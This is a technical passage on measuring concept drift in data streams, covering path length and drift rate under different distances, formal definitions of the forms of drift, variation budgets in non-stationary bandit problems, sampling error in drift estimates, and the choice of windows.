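path length(t,u) = lim_{n→∞} Σ_{k=0}^{n−1} D(t_k, t_{k+1}), where t_k = t + k(u − t)/n.

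The chip drift consists of 100 weekly steps of 0.008, so its path length is 0.8. If the share fell back to 0.1 over the next 100 weeks, the magnitude for the whole 200 weeks would be 0 and the path length 1.6.

The drift rate is the speed at a given moment:

rate(t) = lim_{n→∞} n · D(t − 1/(2n), t + 1/(2n)).

The chip distribution drifts at a constant rate of 0.008 per week. The rate is infinite at an instantaneous jump. The average rate over a period is the path length divided by the duration, so it is still 0.008 per week over the 200 weeks of rise and fall, even though the distribution ends where it began.

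Nobody can take these limits in practice, because each step needs a window with enough data, and sampling noise adds apparent movement to every step.

### Why path length and rate need a metric

The next table divides the rise from 0.1 to 0.9 into an increasing number of equal steps and adds up the distances. The first row has a single step, so its total is the drift magnitude.

| Number of steps | Total variation | Hellinger | KL, from old to new |
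|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.632 | 1.758 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.650 | 0.879 |
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.655 | 0.176 |
| 100 | 0.800 | 0.656 | 0.018 |
| 1,000 | 0.800 | 0.656 | 0.002 |

If D is a metric, the path length is at least the magnitude, by the triangle inequality. Webb and colleagues add that the two are equal when the drift is monotone, meaning that it moves steadily from the old concept to the new one. In the chip-card example, this is true for total variation but not for the Hellinger distance, which they use in their own case study. The share of chip cards never reverses direction, yet the Hellinger path length is 0.656 and the magnitude is 0.632.

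The reason is geometric. Each distribution can be plotted as the point (√p, √(1 − p)), where p is the share of chip cards, and these points form a quarter circle of radius 1. The Hellinger distance is the length of the straight line between two points, divided by √2. Points inside the circle do not correspond to any distribution, so a drift has to follow the arc, which is longer than the straight line. The arc from p = 0.1 to p = 0.9, also divided by √2, has length 0.656, and no route between them can be shorter.

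To check whether a drift took a detour, an analyst should therefore compare its Hellinger path length with the length of the shortest arc, arccos(1 − H²)/√2, where H is the magnitude. The shortest arc is only 4% longer than the magnitude in this example, and at most 11% longer in general. The measured speed also depends on the choice of distance. The chip drift has a constant speed in total variation, but in Hellinger distance it slows from 0.0094 per week at the start to 0.0057 when the share is 0.5, then speeds up again.

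The KL divergence fails more seriously. For two nearby shares p and p + s,

KL ≈ s² / (2p(1 − p)).

Halving the step s divides each term by four and doubles the number of terms, so the total halves. In this example the sum over n steps is exactly 1.758/n, which tends to zero. A KL path length would therefore be zero for any smooth drift of the chip share, however far it went. The drift rate fails in the same way, because a divergence of order 1/n² multiplied by n still tends to zero.

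PSI and the energy distance have the same defect. Their totals shrink as the number of steps n grows, to 3.516/n and 1.28/n. The square root of the energy distance is a metric, and its total is 1.13 for any number of steps. Webb and colleagues include the KL divergence in their list of possible distances and say only that a metric "may be desirable". Using a metric is a matter of preference when measuring the magnitude of a drift, but it is necessary for measuring path length and rate.

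The length of the path can be infinite even when the distance is a metric. If the time stamp is one of the attributes, the distributions at any two moments have no value in common, so their total variation distance is 1. The sum over n steps is then n, which grows without limit as the steps get shorter. The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem because it depends on how far the time stamp has moved.

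### Definitions for the forms of drift

Writers on drift often use words such as "abrupt" and "gradual" without defining them. Webb and colleagues turned the common ones into formulas, starting from a stable concept. A concept is stable if, for at least a time φ chosen by the analyst, the distance between its distributions at any two moments is zero. If the stable concepts are numbered in order, concept a lasts from time S_a to time E_a, and the drift from it to the next one lasts from E_a to S_{a+1}.

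| Form of drift | Condition | Thresholds besides φ |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | D(E_a, S_{a+1}) < γ | γ |
| Major | D(E_a, S_{a+1}) ≥ γ | γ |
| Abrupt | S_{a+1} − E_a ≤ δ | δ |
| Extended | S_{a+1} − E_a > δ | δ |
| Gradual | D(t, t + ν) ≤ μ at every time t during the drift | ν and μ |
| Incremental | the distance from the old concept never falls, and the distance to the new one never rises | none |
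| Probabilistic | P_t = (1 − f_t) · P_old + f_t · P_new, where f_t rises from 0 to 1 | none |
| Blip | the stream moves to a concept and away from it within a time β | β |
| Recurring | D(S_a, S_b) = 0 for two different concepts a and b | none |
| Cyclical | D(S_a, S_{a+i}) = 0 for every a, in a cycle of i concepts | none |

The chip drift is incremental. It is major if γ is 0.5, and extended if δ is a month. It is also gradual if an analyst allows a total variation distance of μ = 0.05 per ν = 1 week, because the weekly step is 0.008.

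The share could instead rise from 0.1 to 0.9 in eight jumps of 0.1, twelve weeks apart. The magnitude and the path length would still be 0.8. If φ is 10 weeks, each plateau between jumps is a stable concept and the stream has eight abrupt drifts. If φ is 20 weeks, the eight jumps form a single extended drift. Whether that drift is gradual depends on ν and μ. It is not gradual under a limit of 0.05 per week, because a week with a jump exceeds the limit. Under a limit of 0.2 per 20 weeks, both this drift and the steady rise are gradual.

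In probabilistic drift, the data come from a mixture of two concepts, and the new concept's share gradually grows. Webb and colleagues give the example of engineers replacing a sensor in a network. While they test the new sensor, they switch both sensors on and off, and the new one supplies a growing share of the readings. The chip drift also fits this definition, since the distribution at any share between 0.1 and 0.9 is a mixture of the distributions at those two shares. A numeric feature whose average moves gradually from 0 to 10 can drift incrementally without drifting probabilistically. Halfway through, most of its values are near 5, whereas a mixture would have some values near 0 and others near 10.

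Under the paper's own formula, probabilistic drift is always incremental for the common distances, although the paper also states that it need not be. With total variation, for example, the distance from the old concept is f_t times the magnitude, and the distance to the new one is (1 − f_t) times the magnitude. When f_t rises, the first distance cannot fall and the second cannot rise. The paper's statement is true only if switching between the sensors counts as movement. In that case the distribution jumps back and forth, and the smooth mixture exists only for an observer who does not know which sensor is on.

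The paper's example of a blip is Cyber Monday, a day of online discounts after American Thanksgiving. The printed condition for a blip, S_{a+1} − E_a ≤ β, has the same form as the condition for abrupt drift, so it limits how long the change of concept takes and not how long the blip lasts. However, the paper's list of symbols describes β as the maximum duration for the drift to and from a concept, which corresponds to S_{a+1} − E_{a−1} ≤ β. The table uses this second condition. For a one-day sale to count as a concept, φ must also be no longer than a day.

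For cyclical drift, Webb and colleagues distinguish which features of the timing are fixed. The seasons have a fixed cycle of 365.24 days. A shop's one-day sales have a fixed length but may come at irregular intervals. A shop that opens at the same hour every day has a fixed start for one of its concepts, but the time it takes to fill with customers varies. These regularities make some aspects of the drift predictable, unlike those of a stock market crash. But the definition requires a distance of exactly zero between, say, this winter and the next. No two real winters are that alike, so applying it to data requires a further tolerance, which the paper does not provide.

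### Subjective labels and missing plateaus

Webb and colleagues call the definitions "inherently subjective" because they depend on the thresholds φ, δ, β, γ, ν and μ. They see a benefit in formulas that make these choices visible, but recommend reporting objective measures such as magnitude, duration, path length and rate instead. These measures avoid the thresholds, though their values still depend on which distance is used. Their list also includes drift frequency and cycle duration, which are less objective because both rely on stable concepts and therefore on φ.

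Terms such as "abrupt drift" assume that a stream consists of stable periods with drift in between, which the paper calls "a questionable assumption for many streams". If drift can occur immediately before and after an abrupt change, there is no sensible way to tell a series of abrupt changes from one extended drift. In a stream that changes constantly, such as outdoor temperatures, there may be no times S_a and E_a, in which case most of the labels in the table have no meaning. Magnitude, path length and rate don't depend on stable periods, so they remain usable.

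Sarnelle, Sanchez and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Limited and Gradual Concept Drift Assumption*, tried to derive the threshold for gradual drift from the data. Their learner, COMPOSE, receives labels only at the start and then tracks each class as it moves. They divide the distance the faster class moves in one step by the distance between the two classes before the step. In simulations with two classes moving straight toward each other, the learner's performance dropped when this ratio reached 0.5, the value at which two classes moving at the same speed would meet.

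The ratio is the same when the classes move apart, although that makes the task easier. The team therefore proposed a second ratio, the distance between a class's new and old data divided by the distance between its new data and the old data of the nearest other class. When this ratio is 1, the two distances are equal and the learner has to guess. This gives "gradual" an objective meaning, but only for learners that follow classes in this way. It also requires labels for both the old and the new data at each step, which COMPOSE does not have.

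In their experiments, Sarnelle and colleagues measure distance by the average gap between pairs of points. Unlike the energy distance, this average does not subtract the gaps within each sample, so a class that has not moved still has a positive drift by this measure.

### The variation budget

A separate line of research, on repeated decisions in a changing environment, arrived at a sum very similar to path length. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, consider someone who chooses an action x at each of T steps and pays a cost f_t(x). The cost function f_t may change from step to step. They measure the variation of the sequence as

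variation = Σ_{t=2}^{T} max_x |f_t(x) − f_{t−1}(x)|

and assume that it does not exceed a limit V_T, the variation budget. Path length describes what a stream did, whereas the budget limits what it may do. Besbes and colleagues use the limit to bound the loss of a decision maker in the worst case.

If the actions are models and the costs are their expected losses, each term of the sum is the largest change in any model's expected loss, which is the discrepancy between successive distributions. The variation is therefore a path length with the discrepancy as the distance. In the chip example, if one model always predicts "chip" and the other always predicts "no chip", a rise of 0.008 in the share of chip cards lowers the first model's error rate by 0.008 and raises the second's by the same amount. The variation over the whole drift is 0.8, the same as the path length in total variation.

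The budget does not determine when or how the change happens. Besbes and colleagues illustrate this with two sequences that both have a variation of 1/2, one in which the best action moves continuously and one in which it jumps. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (2014), by the same three authors, concerns a gambler who repeatedly chooses among slot machines whose average payouts change. One sequence of average payouts spreads a budget of 3 over the whole period, and another uses it all in the first third.

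Three versions of the chip stream show how differently a distribution can move under the same budget. In the first, the share jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 in one week. In the second, it climbs by 0.008 a week for 100 weeks. In the third, it alternates between 0.1 and 0.108 for 100 weeks.

| Measure | One jump | Steady climb | Alternation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path length, total variation | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
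| Magnitude, total variation | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Greatest distance from the start | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.008 |
| Largest weekly step | 0.8 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Number of weeks with a change | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Path length, Hellinger | 0.632 | 0.656 | 0.927 |

All three streams have a total variation budget of 0.8, although the share in the third hardly moves. With the Hellinger distance, the alternating stream has the longest path, because that distance gives more weight to changes in small probabilities. Du (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Online Learning for Concept Drift Adaptation*, writes that the summed distance between successive distributions captures both the frequency and the magnitude of changes. The sum depends on both, but neither can be recovered from it.

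Other researchers count the steps at which the distribution changes. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Contextual Bandits in Non-stationary Worlds*, point out that this count can be meaningless under slow drift, where there are many changes but little overall variation. In the table, the count is 100 times as large for the climb as for the jump, although the share travels equally far in both. The count does, however, distinguish these two streams, which the budget cannot do. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *A New Algorithm for Non-stationary Contextual Bandits*, use both measures. Their summed total variation omits the factor ½, so the chip drift would be 1.6 by their measure.

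It also matters whether the budget measures change in the distributions or only in their effects. Luo and colleagues study a learner that picks actions according to a policy, such as a rule for choosing which news story to show a visitor. They define one budget from the largest change in any policy's expected reward, and another from the change in the whole distribution of visitors and rewards. They prove that the reward budget is never larger than the distribution budget. It can be far smaller, because if rewards become more erratic while their averages stay the same, the distribution changes but adds nothing to the reward budget. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (2026) also notes that variation in the average rewards does not necessarily limit the total variation between distributions.

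A budget may grow with the length of the stream. Besbes and colleagues give the example of a sequence whose step at time t has size 1/√t. The sequence need not converge, but its total variation up to time T grows only like √T. The average change per step is about 0.02 after 10,000 steps and about 0.002 after a million.

*SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out tasks on changing websites, still uses this idea. It defines one budget for changes in the rewards and another for changes in the probabilities of what happens after an action. Its combined budget multiplies the second budget by the number of steps in a task, because a change in what follows an action can affect all the later steps.

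A budget counts only the steps, so some analysts also track the distance from the starting point. Michel, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis*, do this for features of network traffic. They compute the average distance between successive periods and the average distance of later periods from the first, then judge each feature by the worse of the two stability scores. They use both because a slow, steady drift is invisible from one period to the next but accumulates relative to the start.

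For the chip streams, the average weekly step is 0.008 in all three cases. The average distance from the start is about 0.40 for the steady climb and 0.004 for the alternation, so it distinguishes real displacement from back-and-forth movement. However, it is also about 0.40 for a jump halfway through the period, so it does not distinguish a jump from a steady climb. Michel and colleagues write that an abrupt change is visible in the step-by-step distances. The jump does stand out in the individual distances, as a single value of 0.8, but not in their average, which the score uses.

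### Frequency and volatility

Webb and colleagues define the drift frequency in a period as the number of stable concepts that start in it. They illustrate it with two people, Alice and Bob, who alternate between exercise and rest. Alice is fitter and needs shorter breaks, so her pulse and other vital signs change from one state to the other more often. The frequency does not depend on the size of the changes, so Alice's pulse might still vary less than Bob's.

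A related measure, stream volatility, is the interval between successive alarms from a drift detector. Huang and colleagues proposed it, and Chen (2016) describes it in *Characterizing Drifts for Proactive Drift Detection in Data Streams*. Both call it a rate of change, but it does not measure how far the distribution moves, so a stream with an alarm every 1,000 points may move slightly or greatly each time. The intervals also depend on the detector. According to Chen, few detectors cope well with gradual drift, so a large but slow movement may produce hardly any alarms.

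Huang and colleagues also look for shifts in volatility. They compare the variance of the intervals in two stretches of the stream and declare a shift if the ratio of the variances differs from 1 by more than a chosen tolerance. This definition can miss an obvious change. If the intervals first alternate between 90 and 110 points and later between 490 and 510, drift has become about five times rarer, but the variance is the same in both stretches. Chen criticizes the use of the average interval to predict the next change. Electricity use varies with the season and the time of day, so its average is a poor forecast for any particular hour. The same can be true of drift, so Chen's method learns how a stream passes from one typical pattern of intervals to another.

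### Plotting the path

A map can show what a single number leaves out. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026), in *dashi*, present a software library that draws the path of a distribution as a line through a series of points, one for each period. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the data into periods, such as months, and estimate a distribution for each.
2. Compute the distance between every pair of periods. The library uses the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, with logarithms to base 2 so that it runs from 0 to 1.
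3. Place the periods as points in two or three dimensions so that the distances between the points match the computed distances as closely as possible. This technique is called multidimensional scaling.
4. Connect the points in order of time with a smooth curve.

On such a map, an abrupt drift appears as a wide gap between successive points and a gradual drift as a steady trail. Seasonal drift produces loops or places the same months of different years close together. Separate clusters indicate periods with different distributions. The analyst does not need to decide in advance which periods are stable.

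The team applied the library to 2,574,230 emergency calls in the Valencian region of Spain from 2014 to 2025. They first used a language model to turn the dispatchers' notes into embeddings, then reduced these to three dimensions. The results show an abrupt change at the end of 2014, which Fernández-Narro and colleagues attribute to new protocols and a new system for storing information. The map also shows a continuous drift over the years, a prominent shift in July 2021 and an axis that separates warm months from cold ones. A plot of the embeddings' distribution over time shows another change in March 2020, whose source the team has not identified. Path length would have combined all these movements into one total.

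A bend in the path on such a map does not always mean that the drift changed direction. With the library's distance, chip shares of 0.1 and 0.9 are 0.729 apart, and each is 0.383 from a share of 0.5. Because 0.383 + 0.383 is more than 0.729, the three points cannot lie on a straight line. An accurate map of this steady drift therefore places the midpoint about 0.12 to one side of the line between the endpoints.

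Reducing many dimensions to two or three also loses information, so months that lie close together on the map may have quite different distributions. The curve between two points is only an interpolation. With monthly points, a change that lasts a day may not be visible.

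## How well can drift be estimated from a finite stream?

The examples so far used exact probabilities. On a real stream, an analyst must estimate them from records. Random error in these estimates makes a distribution appear to drift even when it is constant. Longer windows reduce the error, but they also average over more of the real change.

### From two windows to a distance

Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2022) note that many methods for detecting drift without labels compare the sample distributions of two time windows. Measurement usually works in the same way:

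1. Choose two windows, such as the records from March and those from April.
2. Estimate a distribution in each. The simplest estimate is the share of records in each cell, where a cell is one value or one combination of values.
3. Compute the distance between the two estimates. Statisticians call the result a plug-in estimate, because it plugs estimated probabilities into the formula for the distance.
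4. Compare the result with the distance that chance alone would give.

A permutation baseline estimates which distances are typical when both windows come from the same distribution. The analyst pools the records from both windows, shuffles them, splits them into two groups of the original sizes and computes the distance between the groups, then repeats this 1,000 times. A simpler baseline splits one window at random into two halves. Each half has only half as many records as a full window, so this baseline is about 1.4 times as high as it should be for comparing full windows.

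Past variation can also serve as a baseline. The monitoring tool NannyML divides a reference period into chunks, computes a drift score for each chunk, and uses the mean and standard deviation of the scores to set a range of expected scores. This range reflects ordinary differences between chunks, such as the effect of holidays, which shuffling would remove.

The baseline can be high. Of the borrowers described earlier, 50% have missed no payments, 30% have missed one and 20% have missed two. If this distribution doesn't change and each window holds 100 borrowers, the estimated total variation distance still averages 0.077. Drifts A and B both have a true distance of 0.1, so either would be hard to distinguish from chance in windows of this size.

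### Why the estimate is too high

Total variation adds up absolute differences, so random errors in different cells do not cancel. If there is no drift and each window has n independent records, the difference between the two estimated shares of cell i has a standard deviation of √(2p_i(1 − p_i)/n), where p_i is the true share. The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Adding up the cells and halving the sum gives

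expected total variation ≈ (1/√(πn)) · Σ_i √(p_i(1 − p_i)).

For k equally likely cells, this is √((k − 1)/(πn)), and it is smaller when the cells' probabilities are unequal. The approximation needs at least a few records per cell.

With 1,000 records per window, the expected distance is 0.036 for 5 cells and 0.28 for 243 cells, the number of combinations of five features with three values each. Reducing it to 0.01 would require about 13,000 records per window for 5 cells and 770,000 for 243.

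Plug-in estimates of the other common distances have similar problems, and those of the KL divergence are especially unreliable. With 243 equally likely cells and 1,000 records, about four cells are empty in a typical window, so the estimated divergence is almost always infinite.

Estimation error affects path length most, because every step adds its own error. The table shows the expected path length estimate for a stream of about 100,000 records that has 5 equally likely cells and never drifts.

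| Records per window | Number of steps | Expected distance per step | Expected path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.011 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.036 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.113 | 113 |

Making the windows ten times shorter multiplies the false path length by about 32. Webb and colleagues define path length by taking ever shorter steps, but doing this on a finite stream would mostly add up noise.

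### Correcting the estimate

Subtracting the no-drift baseline from the estimate often removes too much. Suppose the share of "yes" answers moves from 0.5 to 0.6 and each window has 1,000 records. The plug-in estimate is then very close to the true distance of 0.1 on average, because random error rarely reverses the sign of so large a difference. Subtracting the baseline of 0.018 would make the estimate too low.

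Subtracting the baseline removes much more of the true path length when the steps are small. In the chip-card example, the share of payments with a chip card climbs by 0.008 a week for 100 weeks, so the true path length is 0.8. With 1,000 payments a week, the expected estimate is about 1.70 and the baseline about 1.57. The difference is 0.13, less than a fifth of the true length. Ten-week windows work better here because they make each step about ten times as large and reduce the random error by a factor of about three. If the analyst also includes a stable window before and after the climb, the estimated path length is almost exactly 0.8.

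A more sophisticated correction changes the estimator itself. Jiao, Han and Weissman (2017), in *Minimax Estimation of the L1 Distance*, estimate the sum of absolute differences, which is twice the total variation distance. The plug-in estimate is inaccurate in cells where the two probabilities p and q are nearly equal, because the function |p − q| has a kink at p = q. Their estimator uses the plain difference in cells where p and q are clearly apart. Elsewhere it replaces the absolute value with a polynomial, which can be estimated without bias. A simpler correction based on a Taylor expansion is not enough because, as *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (2016) explains, such expansions can fail where the function is not smooth.

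In the worst case, the new estimator with n records is about as accurate as the plug-in estimate with n · ln n records. With 1,000 records, it would match the plug-in estimate with about 6,900, which would cut the error by a factor of about 2.6. These figures are rough because the theorem does not give the constant factors. The theorem also shows that no estimator can improve on this worst-case rate. For k cells, any method needs on the order of k/ln k records. Ten features with five bins each have 9.8 million cells, so even the best method would need on the order of 600,000 records per window.

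*Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) bounds the bias of an estimator that adds a constant c to each count in the second window, so that no cell has an estimated probability of zero. This smoothing keeps the estimated divergence finite, but the estimate can depend heavily on c. Suppose the true shares of borrowers in three cells are known to be (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) in the first period, and a window of 100 borrowers in the second has counts of 50, 50 and 0. The estimated KL divergence of the first from the second is 0.46 with c = 1, 0.59 with c = 0.5 and 1.37 with c = 0.01.

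Adding c to every count in both windows multiplies the estimated total variation distance by n/(n + kc), where n is the number of records in each window and k is the number of cells. With 1,000 records, 243 cells and c = 1, the false drift falls from 0.28 to 0.22, but real drift also shrinks by 20%. More refined smoothing has limits too. Jiao and colleagues prove that, when one distribution is known, plugging an estimate of the other into the distance cannot achieve the optimal worst-case error rate if that estimate was made without using the known distribution.

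Estimating drift in numeric data requires a further assumption. Jiao and colleagues cite an older result on the lowest error rate any classifier can reach in telling two continuous distributions apart. This error rate is directly related to total variation. The result implies that, for any estimator and sample size, the expected error in estimating total variation is nearly 0.5 for some pair of distributions. In the worst case, then, no estimator does much better than always answering 0.5. Binning the data avoids the problem by ignoring differences within each bin.

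A kernel density estimate instead assumes that the distribution is fairly smooth. It replaces each record with a small bump and averages the bumps. Wide bumps reduce random error but blur real differences, just as wide bins do.

MMD needs no density estimate, and its square can be estimated without bias by averaging the similarities between records and leaving out each record's similarity to itself. Without drift, the estimate is zero on average and sometimes negative. This works well for a single comparison, but a path length requires the square root, and any rule for handling the negative values brings back an upward bias.

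### Many features

Even with unlimited data, total variation and Hellinger distance become less informative as the number of features grows. Webb and colleagues proved in 2017 that adding features can never reduce either distance. Let x be a combination of values of the original features and z a combination of values of the added ones. The probability of x is the sum of the probabilities of (x,z) over all z, so

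|P_t(x) − P_u(x)| = |Σ_z (P_t(x,z) − P_u(x,z))| ≤ Σ_z |P_t(x,z) − P_u(x,z)|.

Summing both sides over x and halving them gives the distance for the original features on the left and the distance for all the features on the right. For a conditional distribution such as P(X|Y), the result applies to features added to X but not to features added to the condition Y.

Many small changes can therefore add up to a distance near the maximum. The next table gives the true Hellinger distance when each of d independent yes-or-no features changes by the same amount.

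| Number of features d | Each share moves from 0.5 to 0.6 | Each share moves from 0.5 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 1.000 |

With one feature, H is about twice as large for the second drift as for the first, but with 1,000 features it is almost the same for both. If the features are independent, using −ln(1 − H²) undoes this saturation, because it grows in proportion to the number of features. It is 0.005 per feature for the first drift and 0.021 for the second. However, real features are rarely independent, and this quantity is not a metric.

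Sampling error can make drift look much larger than it is. Twenty yes-or-no features have more than a million combinations. If these are equally likely, two windows of 1,000 records will have almost no combinations in common. The estimated total variation between the windows is then about 0.999, even if there is no drift.

The error can also change over time, which complicates comparisons within a stream. In the Australian electricity data, Webb and colleagues compare the 30 days before each date with the 30 days after it, so each window has 1,440 half-hourly records. Until May 1997, three of the five input features are constant. The other two are divided into five bins each, which makes 25 combinations, so chance produces a distance of at most about 0.07 if the records are independent. Once all five features vary, there are 3,125 possible combinations. If these were equally common, chance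 would produce a distance of about 0.69.

Real prices and demand are spread much less evenly than that, and the opening of the market between the states was certainly a real change. But part of the higher drift afterwards may be sampling error, and the plots have no baseline to show how much. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates add noise that accumulates with the number of features.

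One response is to measure the drift of single features and small groups of features separately. Another is to simplify the joint distribution. Lee, Piatkowski and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Divergences between Discrete Decomposable Models*, use models that build it from small, overlapping groups of features. They compute the exact Hellinger distance or KL divergence between two such models, which would otherwise be infeasible when there are many features. The computing time grows exponentially with the size of the largest group, not with the total number of features. The result is only as accurate as the models, and a Hellinger distance near 1 is still hard to interpret.

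### Measuring drift along principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) can also simplify numeric data. It rotates the data to new axes, the principal components, which are uncorrelated and ordered from largest variance to smallest. *A PCA-Based Change Detection Framework for Multidimensional Data Streams* (Qahtan, Alharbi and colleagues, 2015) uses PCA to project the data onto fewer dimensions, which makes densities easier to estimate and compare.

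In *PCA-based drift and shift quantification framework for multidimensional data*, Goldenberg and Webb identify shortcomings in earlier versions of this approach and adapt it from detecting drift to measuring it. They generated test data with true Hellinger distances from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01, and sample sizes from 100 to 10,000. In each case, they changed only the means, only the variances or only the correlations. They could therefore compare an estimate with the true distance, which is impossible on a real stream. Goldenberg's doctoral thesis, *Understanding Distribution Evolution in High Dimensional Data Streams* (2025), continues this work and also forecasts whole distributions.

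Rotating the features onto their principal components can reveal a change in correlation. Suppose two normal features have standard deviation 1, and their correlation falls from 0.8 to 0. Each feature's own distribution stays the same, so the Hellinger distance is zero for each feature, but the joint distance is 0.39. The first principal component of the old data is the direction in which both features rise together. The variance along it falls from 1.8 to 1, which gives a Hellinger distance of 0.15. The second is the direction in which one feature rises as the other falls. The variance along it grows from 0.2 to 1, which gives a distance of 0.37.

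Analysts often keep only the components with the largest variances. In this example, the first component accounts for 90% of the variance in the old data, but dropping the second would hide most of the drift. Tveten (2019), in *Which principal components are most sensitive to distributional changes?*, shows that for two normally distributed features, the component with the least variance is almost always the more sensitive one if a single parameter changes. His simulations indicate the same for a wide range of changes with more features.

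NannyML compresses new records with components learned from the reference data, reconstructs the records and measures the reconstruction error. This error depends on the part of each record that lies along the dropped components, so a shift along a kept component can leave the error unchanged.

### Choosing the windows

A window's distribution is the average of the distributions in force during the window. Hinder and colleagues weight this average by how often data arrive, so busy hours count for more than quiet ones. Averaging usually makes a drift look smaller. In the chip-card example, the share climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 over 100 weeks. The average share is 0.14 in the first ten weeks and 0.86 in the last ten, so the distance between these two windows is 0.72 instead of 0.8. If the share then falls back to 0.1 over the next 100 weeks, the climb and the fall both have an average share of 0.5.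 The distance between these 100-week windows is zero, although the share moved by 0.8 in each.

Short windows avoid this blurring, but they contain fewer records. With 100 payments a week, successive weeks of the climb differ by 0.008, while chance alone gives an average distance of about 0.056 when the share is near 0.5. Successive ten-week windows differ by 0.08, and chance alone gives only 0.018. The best length depends on how fast the distribution moves and how soon it might reverse, which the analyst may not know in advance.

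The length also determines which kind of change is visible. Webb and colleagues showed this in 2017 with airline flight data. The inputs include the airline, flight number, two airports, departure time and flight length, and the label records whether the flight arrived on time. The researchers used the day of the week only to divide the data.

During the first two weeks, the input distribution changes greatly from Friday to Saturday and again from Saturday to Sunday, less from Sunday to Monday, and much less between successive weekdays. The two weeks as a whole hardly differ, because the daily changes follow a weekly cycle that averages out over each full week. After that, the daily pattern breaks down and the distance between successive weeks rises sharply. The dataset does not include dates, so Webb and colleagues could only suggest weather or public holidays as reasons.

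The time of day contributes most to the daily drift for most of the period, while the airports and flight length change most from week to week. The share of flights labeled as on time has no weekly cycle and drifts most between the second and third weeks.

The right scale depends on the question. An airline planning tomorrow's staffing needs the daily figures, while one checking whether last month's model still fits would learn more from the weekly ones. A window that does not match the weekly cycle can mislead both airlines. Suppose weekdays all have one distribution and weekend days another. A window from Monday to Friday contains no weekend days, but the next five days contain two. The distance between these windows is 40% of the distance between a weekday and a weekend day, even if every week is identical.

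### The Window Dilemma

Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue in *The Window Dilemma* that perceived drift is a product of windowing and not necessarily of the process that generates the data. An analyst who wants to compare the distributions at times i and j has only the records between them and must split them at some point k. The two parts represent the distributions at i and j well only if k is in the right place, but finding that place would require already knowing those distributions.

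Their example is a normal variable with a standard deviation of 1 whose mean rises from 0 to 10 over 100 units of time. Cutting the stream near the start captures the first distribution well but mixes many distributions in the second part. A cut near the end does the reverse. A cut in the middle gives two equal parts, but their distributions overlap more than those at the start and end of the stream.

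If the mean in this example rises steadily, the averages of the two parts differ by 5 wherever the cut falls, so the Wasserstein distance between them is always half the true value of 10. The total variation distance is between 0.79 and 0.84 for any cut from time 1 to time 99, whereas the true value is almost exactly 1. Both distances understate the drift, but the cut point k has little effect on them. It matters more when the drift is abrupt. If the mean jumps from 0 to 10 at time 50, a cut at 50 gives the correct Wasserstein distance of 10, but a cut at 25 gives 6.7.

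Windowing does not make the drift look larger than it is in any of these cases. This holds in general for total variation and Wasserstein distance, because the distance between two averages is never greater than the largest distance between a distribution in the first window and one in the second. Hinder and colleagues also state that a process has drift exactly when some two windows have different distributions. If the process never changes, every window has the same distribution whatever the choice of k, and any drift that appears in the data comes from sampling error. So the argument is right that windows affect the measured size of a drift and can hide it, but windowing alone does not create drift.

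Gower-Winter and colleagues' second reason for calling drift detection ill-posed is that nobody can usually verify an alarm on a real stream. This is a serious problem for anyone who claims to have found when a concept changed, but it matters less for a measurement between stated windows. For example, the distance between the March and April distributions is well defined even if nobody knows what happened on 31 March. Gower-Winter and colleagues are right, however, that the duration, magnitude, path length and rate of a drift all depend on the choice of windows, so a path length means little unless the window length is reported with it.

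Their experiments instead test whether drift detectors make classifiers more accurate. They tested a range of classifiers on 11 streams, including the electricity data. Some used a detector to decide when to start learning afresh. Others were random forests, which combine many decision trees, retrained at fixed intervals without a detector. When the main online forests had to follow the same update schedule, one of the periodically retrained forests was the most accurate of the group on all 11 streams. On eight of them, the best was a forest trained on all past data.

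These results are a good argument for trying periodic retraining before a drift detector, but they are not evidence that the measured drift was an artefact. Gower-Winter and colleagues point out that better classifier performance is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that a detector has found real drift, so a detector can correctly identify drift without improving the classifier.

### When successive records depend on each other

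The formula for the expected distance and the permutation baseline both assume independent records, but in many streams successive records resemble each other. Gower-Winter and colleagues tested a classifier that always predicts the previous label. It was right 84.8% of the time on the electricity data, compared with 57.4% for always predicting the most common label so far. On a dataset of forest cover types it was right 91.4% of the time, more than any other method they tested.

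Dependence of this kind reduces the amount of information in a window. If each record depends only on the one before, and successive records have a correlation of ρ, then for estimating a share, n records are worth about

n · (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent ones. The electricity result implies a correlation of about 0.69 between successive labels. On this simple model, 1,000 labels are worth about 184 independent ones, and the expected total variation distance without drift rises from 0.018 to 0.041. The real labels also follow a daily cycle, so the figures are only approximate.

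A permutation baseline would miss this increase because shuffling individual records destroys the dependence between them. The baseline would stay near 0.018, and an ordinary fluctuation could be mistaken for drift. Cerqueira and colleagues also remove the dependence by shuffling the data before they insert artificial drift, so their benchmark cannot show how often dependence would cause false alarms in the original data.

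A better baseline comes from shuffling whole blocks of records, such as days or weeks, while keeping the order within each block. The blocks have to be longer than the dependence lasts, which leaves fewer of them to shuffle. Two windows of 30 days contain 60 daily blocks but only about eight weekly ones, and eight blocks can be split into two groups of four in only 35 ways.

Dependence can also make the distance smaller than the formula predicts. Airlines repeat much of their timetable every week, so two successive weeks share many flights and differ less than two random samples of the same size from a common pool of flights would.

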